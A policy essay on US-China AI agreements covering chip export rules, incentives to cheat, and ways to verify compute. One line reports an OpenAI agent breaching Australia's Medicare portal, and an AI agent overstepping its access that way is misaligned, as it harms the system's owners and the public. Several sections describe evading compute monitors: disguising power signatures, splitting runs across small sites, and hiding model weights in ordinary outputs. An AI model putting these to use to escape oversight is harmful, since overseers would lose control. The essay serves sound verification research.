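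Some Chinese scholars want stricter controls. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control at a roundtable that China's highest court held in May. Developers would only have to file basic open-source technology with regulators, while frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. In principle, developers would not publish core national-security technology. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid the release of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make a chemical or biological weapon. Cheung and Wang think tiered control is gaining support, but it isn't law.

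An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that there was no need to worry yet, because few people have enough computing power to use the largest models in a way that threatens China. The United States has enough, the engineer said, but it already has stronger models. This argument gets weaker every year as costs fall.

Chinese experts also told Webster that the Americans will probably run into any new danger first, which would give Beijing time to block Chinese releases. This depends on the Americans noticing the danger and telling others quickly. Australia did not learn that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal until about three months later, a delay as long as China's entire lag behind the United States by Raschka's measure.

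### Chinese runs on rented chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy advanced American chips can rent them in another country. Singapore-based Megaspeed, for example, provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. American officials suspect Megaspeed of also diverting chips to China.

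The US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to close this route. Morrison Foerster explains that sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers later. Centers that already had them must get a license within 90 days or risk losing future supplies. Tang adds that overseas data centers serving such customers must identify their end users.

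The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. In 100 days, that many chips could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, a cluster that size could match the results of today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 19 months.

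The rule adds together chips in data centers that are networked to work as one, but a developer might divide a training run among rented data centers with unrelated owners. This is becoming easier as researchers publish better methods of distributed training, in which distant clusters train the same model.

Moonshot seems to depend heavily on rented chips. It expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to them entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). If so, the remote-access rule could slow a leading Chinese developer far more than Anthropic's six-week delay slowed anyone. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way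 to stop companies evading chip controls, and the rule does nothing to make Chinese models safer.

It could also make Chinese training runs harder for Americans to see. If Chinese companies return to data centers in China, Beijing can police them directly, but Washington loses whatever it would have learned from the customer records of foreign data center operators.

Suppose a Beijing company trains a prohibited model on 5,000 rented chips in Malaysia. Only Malaysia can send inspectors to the building, but it isn't a party to a bargain between China and the United States, and its officials may not know what the chips are being used for. Beijing can order the company's executives to stop, and Washington can threaten to cut off the data center owner's supply of chips. If the training continues, each of the three governments could plausibly blame another for failing to stop it.

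The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by requiring each member to apply its criminal law to its own nationals anywhere in the world. An AI agreement could do the same for companies, making China and the United States each responsible for its own developers even when both countries' developers use the same data center in Malaysia.

Washington already considers a company's nationality when it restricts chip exports. Its guidance of May 31, 2026, applies license requirements to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any foreign country, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). It has not accepted a matching duty to restrain American companies abroad. The November rule adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempts buyers with American headquarters,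 as long as the exporter reports the sale. Even a fair rule based on headquarters would miss a developer that hid behind a locally owned company, and enforcing the bargain against that developer would require the host country's help.

### How much time the largest developers could buy

Small developers will not necessarily build AGI first. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, as Barnett notes, and the biggest training runs keep growing. A review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the most important past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If the first AGI requires an enormous cluster, China and the United States could prevent AGI for a while by policing a few dozen organizations.

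Suppose that first run would take 10²⁸ FLOP, or 2.9 million chips for 100 days, using about 4 gigawatts. With tenfold improvement each year, a 1,070-chip cluster could do the same work about three and a half years later. The wait would be a little over seven years with threefold annual improvement and about two years with fiftyfold.

These figures assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate after the leading developers stopped. If major advances need huge experiments, progress would slow and the two governments would have more time to act. Ho gives a reason to doubt that they do. Models improved over the year before his February 2026 post without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explain this more readily than larger training runs do, and small developers can work on data too.

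The governments would also have to act before the leading developers had AI that could do AI research by itself. A stolen copy of such a system, running on a modest cluster, might keep finding cheaper ways to train its successors. If a developer had published a model just short of AGI, others might need only some further training to reach AGI, which would eliminate most of the years in the calculation.

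Finally, the time depends on where new chips go. Barnett recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and having them rent computing from large data centers, where officials can find the chips. The November rule makes renting harder for Chinese companies, which gives them more reason to acquire their own chips. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is also growing rapidly, and neither Beijing nor Washington can send inspectors there without permission.

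## When breaking the bargain would pay

Cheaper training makes it easier for small developers to evade their government, and for the government itself to cheat. Whether a government would cheat depends on what it expects to gain, what it would lose if its rival found out, and how likely the rival is to find out in time.

### Three ways to defect

A state can fail to catch a violator, as China did for years with the makers of CFC-11. It can choose not to look, for example by not inspecting a favored company it suspects of training a prohibited model. Or it can run a secret project of its own.

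Better records and inspectors would help a government that tries to catch violators but fails. If a government isn't trying, its rival can present evidence of violations and make inaction embarrassing. Territorial policing can't stop a secret state project, because the government running the project also controls the police. That government can keep inspectors away from the site, classify the records and prosecute an employee who talks. It also knows exactly what its own inspectors look for.

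Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat well-resourced states as the main threat to an agreement and expect them to cheat covertly, perhaps by spreading a training run over many small data centers. A state might also find enough chips to cheat. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that roughly a million AI chips may be unaccounted for worldwide, and that a site with the power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult but not impossible to hide.

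On the public record, neither country binds its own military and state laboratories, which was the last of the six questions about each. Both countries' AI rules are aimed mainly at companies, and China's army answers to the party. Congress controls the money for secret American programs, and some of its members learn about them, but those members can also keep the programs secret. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for about seven years under secret court orders before a contractor exposed it in 2013.

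Neither government is publicly known to have a secret AGI project. A Soviet program in another field is the best guide to how such a project might work.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relied on each member's promise to prevent the development of biological weapons on its own territory, and it provided no inspectors to check. The Soviet Union signed it that April. Its leaders had decided between 1969 and 1971 to expand their own program using genetic engineering, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016). The program violated the treaty for about 20 years and was classified more highly than the nuclear program.

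Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to do civilian biotechnology. It had 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, according to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999). Civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the accident only 13 years later, as *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts. The leak gave Western governments a strong clue, but they didn't act on it. Davis writes that a senior British official still called the threat of biological weapons "nebulous." Britain and the United States learned how large the Soviet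 biological weapons program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

Moscow faced fairly mild consequences for being found out. British and American experts secretly visited the sites in 1991, their governments were still pressing Russia about the program in 1993, and Western countries later helped convert the laboratories to civilian work.

The people who promoted the Soviet biological weapons program had reasons to exaggerate its value. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, wanted money for Soviet biology and reportedly said that party leaders would refuse to fund ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas finds that the Politburo left most military decisions to the General Staff, where the general in charge of biological weapons also pushed for expansion.

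Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. President Richard Nixon had ended the US offensive program in 1969 and let reporters watch the destruction of the weapons. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still doing the same work. Some of the people breaking the treaty believed they were only keeping up, even though the United States had kept its side of the agreement.

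A secret AGI project would probably need more electricity and scarcer equipment than a biological weapons laboratory. But it might finish in months, long before a defector could reveal it.

### What the cheater compares

A simple model shows how likely detection has to be. Let R be the value to a government of continued restraint, T its gain from finishing a prohibited project undetected, L its loss if the rival catches it first, and p the chance that the rival does so in time. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)T − pL on average, and restraint is worth R. Cheating does not pay when

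p > (T − R) / (T + L)

With R = 20, T = 100 and L = 50, the rival needs a 53 percent chance of catching the project. If AGI is worth ten times as much (T = 1,000), the rival needs a 93 percent chance. These numbers, like the others in the table, are only illustrative.

| Situation | R | T | L | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 100 | 50 | 53% |
| AGI is worth ten times as much | 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 93% |
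| Getting caught costs less | 20 | 100 | 10 | 73% |
| Restraint is worth more | 60 | 100 | 50 | 27% |
| The government expects to lose control of AGI | 20 | −100 | 50 | None |

Using a single number for R leaves out the effect of trust, because a government will value its own restraint less if it thinks its rival is probably cheating. If R fell to −50 in the starting case, restraint would be as bad as getting caught, so even certain detection would not make it the better choice.

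T is calculated as if the project were certain to work. If a project worth 1,000 had an even chance of success and would gain nothing if it failed, T would be 500 and the required chance of detection would fall from 93 to 87 percent. L is calculated as if the rival had proof and acted on it. A government that looked away can blame the company, so it may have less to lose than one that ran the project itself.

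The relevant value of p is the government's own estimate, which could be far too low if it comes from the officials proposing the project. The model also assumes that a government has a single set of aims, but Ovchinnikov and the Soviet state wanted different things from the same program.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar calculation to a pause between two leading AI powers and finds that a much lower chance of detection is enough. In its example, restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout is worth 3.2, and a country caught cheating falls back into an open race worth 1.0. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating because a successful breakout is worth only 28 percent more than restraint.

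But at that level of monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A rival that feared recklessness or miscalculation would want a much higher chance of detection.

### Racing the inspectors

If a secret project has a 10 percent chance of being detected each month, the rival would catch a six-month project 47 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁶) and a three-month project 27 percent of the time. Both figures are below the 53 percent needed in the starting case, which would require a monthly chance of about 12 percent for the six-month project and 22 percent for the three-month one.

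The rival also needs time to respond. If it takes two months to confirm the evidence and restart its own development, it must discover a six-month project within the first four months. The chance of detection in time falls to 34 percent for the six-month project and 10 percent for the three-month project. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) says that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

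As training becomes more efficient, a government could finish a training run sooner on the same chips. If efficiency improved tenfold in a year, a run that takes six months today would take about 18 days a year from now. If the rival had a 10 percent chance of noticing the run each month, it would have only a 6 percent chance of noticing the shorter one. But the project's staff would first have to gather chips and do experiments, and the rival could discover the project during that time.

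A constant monthly chance of detection is also a simplification. A rival that has missed a project for three months may keep missing it for the same reason, such as a good cover story. In that case, the cumulative chance of detection grows more slowly than the calculation suggests.

The longer a pause lasts, the less time the lagging country would need to catch up by cheating, even if neither country improves its models during the pause, because both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that one country starts six months behind. If that country cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, longer than its six-month lag, because it would gain less from copying the leader as it got closer. If it complied for a year before cheating, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7.

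Each country therefore has to pay for closer monitoring as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, this cost exceeds the benefit of cooperating after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. The payoffs and costs are assumptions, so the dates aren't forecasts. The problem would be smaller if an agreement also limited the supply of new chips.

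Governments could compare possible agreements by the advantage each would give to the first state to break it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes this test and warns that agreements based only on verification may be easy to break suddenly. A state could switch its clusters from permitted work to a prohibited run and finish before its rival was ready.

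### Would a government want to finish?

T is very large only if AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage over the other great power. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive military advantage would require a very rapid jump in ability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or intervene.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a state with AGI could not rely on destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. It could not test the plan under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, isolate its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. But Karl Mueller notes in the same collection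 that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thought AGI would bring dominance might still cheat to get it.

Cheating might not benefit a country even if it overtakes its rival. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats throughout a three-year pause and passes the level at which the leader paused, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it resumes development. In that case, the follower would benefit from cheating only if it could use its temporary lead.

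Breaking the bargain would also pay only if a government expected to control the AGI it built. Suppose that a controlled AGI is worth 1,000 to it and an uncontrolled one −10,000. If it puts the risk of losing control above about 9 percent, T falls below the 20 it gets from restraint, and it has no reason to build AGI even if nobody is watching. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

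Katzke and Futerman describe the resulting choice as a "trust dilemma," or assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

They also give an example in which restraint fails. The United States thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. If Chinese policing convinced it that the chance of China building superintelligence was only 5 percent, it would do better to wait.

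Other models support part of this argument. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation is more stable when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first. It assumes, however, that one of the two countries will build AGI whatever they choose, so it addresses how carefully the countries build AGI rather than whether they ban it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that accumulate over time could also make cooperation possible.

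In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) objects that fear of disaster may not stop a race already under way. If each government expects the other to build AGI anyway, a disaster could strike both whoever goes first. The choice between going first and waiting then depends only on the prize for winning, however large the disaster would be.

Tan's starting assumption no longer holds under a working bargain, because a government that waits can expect its rival to wait too. But the assumption could hold again if either government suspected the other of cheating, so a false alarm could be as dangerous as a missed violation.

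Fear of losing control can also make a threat to retaliate less believable. In a scenario where Gan puts the risk of catastrophe from a race at 80 percent, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race. A follower that knew this would have little reason to fear being caught. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous.

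### China's chips and America's lead

For China, L includes the foreign technology it would lose if the United States caught it cheating, so L would fall once China could make enough advanced chips itself. In the table, lowering L from 50 to 10 raises the required chance of detection from 53 to 73 percent.

American chip controls can also lower R, because Washington can't threaten to take away chips it already withholds. The November 2026 rule on rented chips used up some of this leverage. Offering to restore access in return for verified restraint would raise R, though Sheehan opposes such a trade.

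China would still have other things to fear, including sanctions and a renewed American project. Katzke and Futerman think a state might even attack a rival's data centers to stop the rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Beijing can threaten to cut off American industry's supply of rare earths, but that threat will weaken if the United States finds other suppliers.

The United States' lead could raise R, because a joint freeze would preserve that lead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone loses security as its rival advances. A leading country with those preferences has a reason to want its rival bound too. In the table, raising R from 20 to 60 lowers the required chance of detection to 27 percent.

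But a leader also has less to fear if the agreement collapses, because it would still be ahead when the race resumed. If that reduced L to zero, the required chance would rise again, to 40 percent. The leader might also be harder to catch because it might need less time to finish a secret project. Daley points out that a government expecting a durable and decisive lead has little reason to accept monitoring in the first place.

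An agreement that favors the leader also gives the follower less reason to keep it. In Gan's main example, each country expects half of the strategic control at stake in a contested race, and cooperation can last up to about 19 months. If the leader expects 55 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the limit falls to about 11 months.

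## What can be verified about AI training in a rival state

A government deciding whether to cheat on an AI agreement has to guess how soon its rival would notice. Suppose China and the United States agreed that anyone carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP must declare it and let the other side monitor it. To verify compliance, each government would need to know where the other country's AI chips are, what the declared chips are doing, and whether anyone is hiding a large stock of undeclared chips.

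A hidden stock of chips could ruin the agreement even if it were a small share of the total. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million advanced AI chips to China. If American monitors could account for 90 percent of them, and the rest were as fast as H100s, the missing chips could fill almost four clusters, each able to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days.

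*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ways to verify compliance by what they require of the suspected country. Satellite images and customs records need no consent, inspections need the country to grant access, and a third group needs special hardware on or near the chips. Researchers have since proposed many more, but the grouping is still useful because it shows which methods a government can start using on its own.

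### What outsiders can see without permission

Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the practical minimum for detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips needs only a chiller like those at hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

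The 10-megawatt limit comes from a test of a single image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody had tried to hide the data centers in that test, and *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites and other methods cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though it does not estimate the probability of finding one.

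A cheater can also stay under the limit by training more slowly. A 10²⁶ FLOP run needs about 4,000 chips and 5.5 megawatts if it takes two years instead of 100 days.

Sales and production records help account for chips that satellites can't see. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch AI located data centers holding 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for the largest data centers.

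Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centers. That would work well for new chips, but less well for chips already sold or smuggled.

Spies and defectors might reveal a project that leaves no trace in images or sales records. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count intelligence work as a separate layer of verification that a state can carry out alone, but they can't say how effective it would be. A defector may also come forward too late, as Pasechnik did.

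### Finding chips through electricity meters

Sites too small for satellites to detect still use a lot of electricity. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculated how easily inspectors in the United States could find a training run spread over many such sites. The smallest site in the calculation has 16 H100s, the most a site could have without being registered under MIRI's draft treaty. With cooling, it uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly the same as 20 American households.

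The power used by AI chips in constant use would be obvious on a home's meter, and usually on a small business's too. Most businesses use much less power at night, but the chips do not. In one sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had demand as steady as a training site's.

Utilities have found loads of this size before. The British Columbia utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the readings on customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 growing sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

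A careful cheater would put the chips on the premises of a much larger electricity user. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip site in the United States. Inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. The table gives the number of visits a year needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years.

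| Size of each site | Sites needed for 10²⁶ FLOP | Visits a year | Sites needed for 10²⁵ FLOP | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 chips | 1 | 329 | 1 | 329 |
| 128 chips | 18 | 1,627 | 2 | 8,239 |
| 16 chips | 131 | 2,649 | 13 | 24,112 |

Splitting a training run across smaller sites gives a cheater more places to hide them, but also increases the chance that inspectors will find at least one. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a determined government could manage even the largest number in the table. However, if small sites could be hidden inside much larger host facilities, inspectors would need about 6,700 visits a year to catch a 10²⁶ FLOP run and about 40,000 to catch a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

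Finishing sooner would not help the cheater much. A training run that took six months instead of two years would need four times as many sites, so inspectors working at the same pace would have about the same chance of finding one before the run ended. They would also often find one early. If their pace gave them a 95 percent chance of finding a site by the end of the run, they would have a 50 percent chance of finding one in roughly the first quarter and an 86 percent chance by the time the run was two-thirds complete.

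More efficient training would greatly help a developer that cheats. If the developer could get the same result with a tenth of the compute, inspectors looking for 16-chip sites would need to make about nine times as many visits.

Parshall also assumes that inspectors find the chips on every visit to a site. If they overlooked the chips half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. The calculation leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid.

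Parshall's method depends most on the assumption that inspectors can trust the electricity records. A government looking for a private violator on its own territory usually can, but its rival can't, because a government running a secret project could alter the records or keep the site out of them. The method would therefore do more to help a state police its developers than to convince its rival that it is doing so. For example, it could have helped Beijing find the hidden cryptocurrency miners in Jiangsu.

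### Inspectors, cameras and witnesses

Many proposed verification technologies don't work yet, but Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could visit declared data centers, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to show that no chips leave. According to MIRI, inspections could start almost immediately, using methods like those of the START nuclear treaties. Governments may still refuse, because inspectors could learn military and commercial secrets.

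Counting chips doesn't show what the chips are computing. If inspectors couldn't tell, they could ask for the machines to be switched off and check that they stayed off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats this as the last resort because it also stops all the legitimate work in the building.

Inspectors could instead limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers to users, but not the much larger amount of data that groups would need to exchange during a big training run. This would require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

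The limit becomes less useful as developers learn to train models over slower connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. It warns that distributed training could make frontier runs physically undetectable within a decade.

People who work on a prohibited training run could reveal it, whatever its size. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews the methods closest to ready, because they need no complicated technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

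A private developer that cheats might have trouble keeping it secret. The 131 small sites in Parshall's example would need cooperative hosts, electricians, internet suppliers and at least one or two full-time repair technicians. A government could keep the secret longer by using its own buildings and staff, as the NSA did with its phone-records program.

### Checking the work without seeing it

The third group of methods should let an inspector check what declared chips are doing without seeing the model or its data. Most designs use a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its hash.

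A developer could use hashes to keep a training log that it can't secretly rewrite:

1. During training, it regularly saves the state of the model and the data it is using, and gives the inspector a hash of each record.
2. Later, the inspector chooses some stretches of the run at random.
3. The developer sends the original records for those stretches to a secure computer that both sides trust.
4. The computer checks that the records match the hashes, then repeats that part of the training to see whether it gets the same result.

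*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar system for companies that pay someone else to train a model. The customer chooses which layers and training steps to check, and the supplier has to reproduce them.

Random checks can be effective even when there are a huge number of records. If a developer had falsified one record in every thousand, 3,200 checks would catch it about 96 percent of the time, however many records there were. If it had falsified one in every ten thousand, the inspector would need about 32,000 checks to have the same chance of catching it.

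Repeating declared work shows that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would also need "compute accounting," Scher and Thiergart's term for adding up the verified work and checking that too little chip time remains for a prohibited run. A data center with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 2.9 million. Accounting for 95 percent of the year's chip time would leave too little for the run, but accounting for only 90 percent would leave more than enough. Two such data centers, each with 5 percent unaccounted for, could also do the run together.

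Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a way to record everything that enters or leaves a data center while revealing very little to an inspector. Devices on the data center's outside connections hash the traffic. Only the hashes go to the inspector, and the operator keeps the original data in case the inspector asks for a check. A passive splitter in the optical fiber gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can confirm that no secrets leak. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side made.

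Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a few engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Nobody has tested the complete design in hardware. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100,000. Other companies' software already processes traffic at close to that higher speed.

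The design has two larger weaknesses. An operator could hide information in a model's ordinary answers and, by the paper's worst-case estimate, smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a 200,000-chip cluster in under three days. The device also doesn't directly prevent secret work. It is meant to stop the results from leaving, and a developer that trained a model to use inside the same building might have little to send out.

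Another approach is on-chip attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign statements about its location or the software it is running. To check its location, several servers send it messages and time the replies. Signals travel about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from within about 200 kilometers. If someone extracts the key, another machine can reply in the chip's place.

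Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate secure processor attached to each AI chip, which could save samples of its memory and control which other chips it communicates with. They estimated in 2024 that researchers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. China and the United States would still have to agree on who would make the processors, since each would have good reason to suspect one made by the other.

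### What the sensor tests found

An electrical sensor outside the chip avoids much of that problem, because the inspector can supply it. The sensor can detect training because the chips in a large run repeat a cycle about once a second, using high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated data to test whether a meter on a whole data center could detect the rhythm of AI training in its power use. If the operator did not disguise the rhythm, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. An operator who disguised it could hide training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but the method still detected at least 87 percent of such runs over a day. In small training experiments, the disguise raised the compute needed for the same result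 by 93 to 267 percent.

Real data centers may be harder to monitor than simulated ones, and other equipment whose power use follows a similar cycle can be mistaken for training. A power meter is also much worse at measuring how much computing took place than at detecting training. Different kinds of calculation use different amounts of energy, so an operator can do more computing than it declares while using no more power than the declared amount could require.

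In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how well power readings can limit hidden work on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster kind of arithmetic. With the greatest extra access they considered, including the right to repeat the declared work under known conditions, this figure fell to 5.9 percent.

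If the 5.9 percent limit also applied to a data center with 100,000 H100s, inspectors couldn't rule out about 1.8 × 10²⁶ hidden operations a year, nearly twice what the rule allows. The true amount might be smaller, because the calculation assumes the cheater has every advantage at once.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of different kinds of work. The software learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds.

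The results are impressive, but they come from one chip and a very small model. The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate per chip, a cluster of 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips that began training together.

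The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the software could learn to accept training and still appear to work normally. Inspectors would therefore still need physical access to the chip so they could control it closely during the recording.

Amodo hosted the chip for Kimpson's experiment and is building a larger pilot on a rack of H200s. The pilot will both monitor network traffic and rerun declared work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar combination, in which isolated computers check random samples and the two sides don't need to trust the same chips.

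Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a second project, at a government-funded research institute. The institute's own team tries to defeat the system without showing Lucid its test plan in advance. Amodo adds that the team will publish failures as well as successes. That should make the results more convincing than a company's tests of its own equipment.

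### How soon the methods could be ready

The main studies agree that verification is possible in principle but differ on what governments could do now. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to very soon, provided they had strong political will and the monitored countries helped. Most of the technologies Scher and Thiergart review would take years to develop, so an early agreement would depend on inspectors.

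Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data center computing but could after five years of serious effort. They assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train models across many sites, algorithms may improve rapidly, and the rules must cover secret military work. Their scheme requires new monitoring hardware in data centers and a separate data center, which both sides have checked and trust, for examining secret records.

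The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start verifying sooner if they let inspectors in, while Harack and colleagues want a system that governments could accept without revealing their secrets.

Baker and colleagues draw on published research and interviews with 18 experts to propose six largely independent layers of verification, three based on technology and three on people. They think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, but they expect cheaters to be able to get around the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress. The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 meeting on gathering trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

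Five years is also long enough for the compute needed to train a given model to fall substantially. If it fell by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP after five years, which about 120 H100s could perform in 100 days. Baker and colleagues designed their system to monitor thousands of chips working for several months, so governments might finish building it after dangerous runs had become too small for it to detect.

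### What each country could check today

Washington probably knows more about the chips in China than Beijing knows about those in the United States. American companies designed many of the advanced chips that China uses, and TSMC made them, so American officials can ask for production and sales records. Those records don't show where smuggled chips went or cover chips that Chinese companies design and make themselves. As China makes more of its own chips, Washington will lose much of this advantage.

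Public sources tell Beijing more about American data centers than they tell Washington about Chinese ones. Building permits, court cases, company accounts and local newspapers often give an American site's location, owner and power supply. Outsiders can still find a good deal about Chinese sites. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the commercial intelligence firm Strider, counted more than 250 AI data centers in China's national network.

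| Method | American checks on China | Chinese checks on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Find most large sites that nobody has disguised | Work equally well, with more public records to help |
| Chip records | Good for legal purchases, poor for smuggled and Chinese-made chips | Weak without help from American companies |
| Electricity records | Need Beijing's cooperation and are hard to trust | Need cooperation from many separate utilities |
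| Inspections and cameras | Could start soon if Beijing agreed | Could start soon if Washington and the companies agreed |
| Traffic monitoring, sensors and repeated training | Still at the stage of designs and small tests | Still at the stage of designs and small tests |

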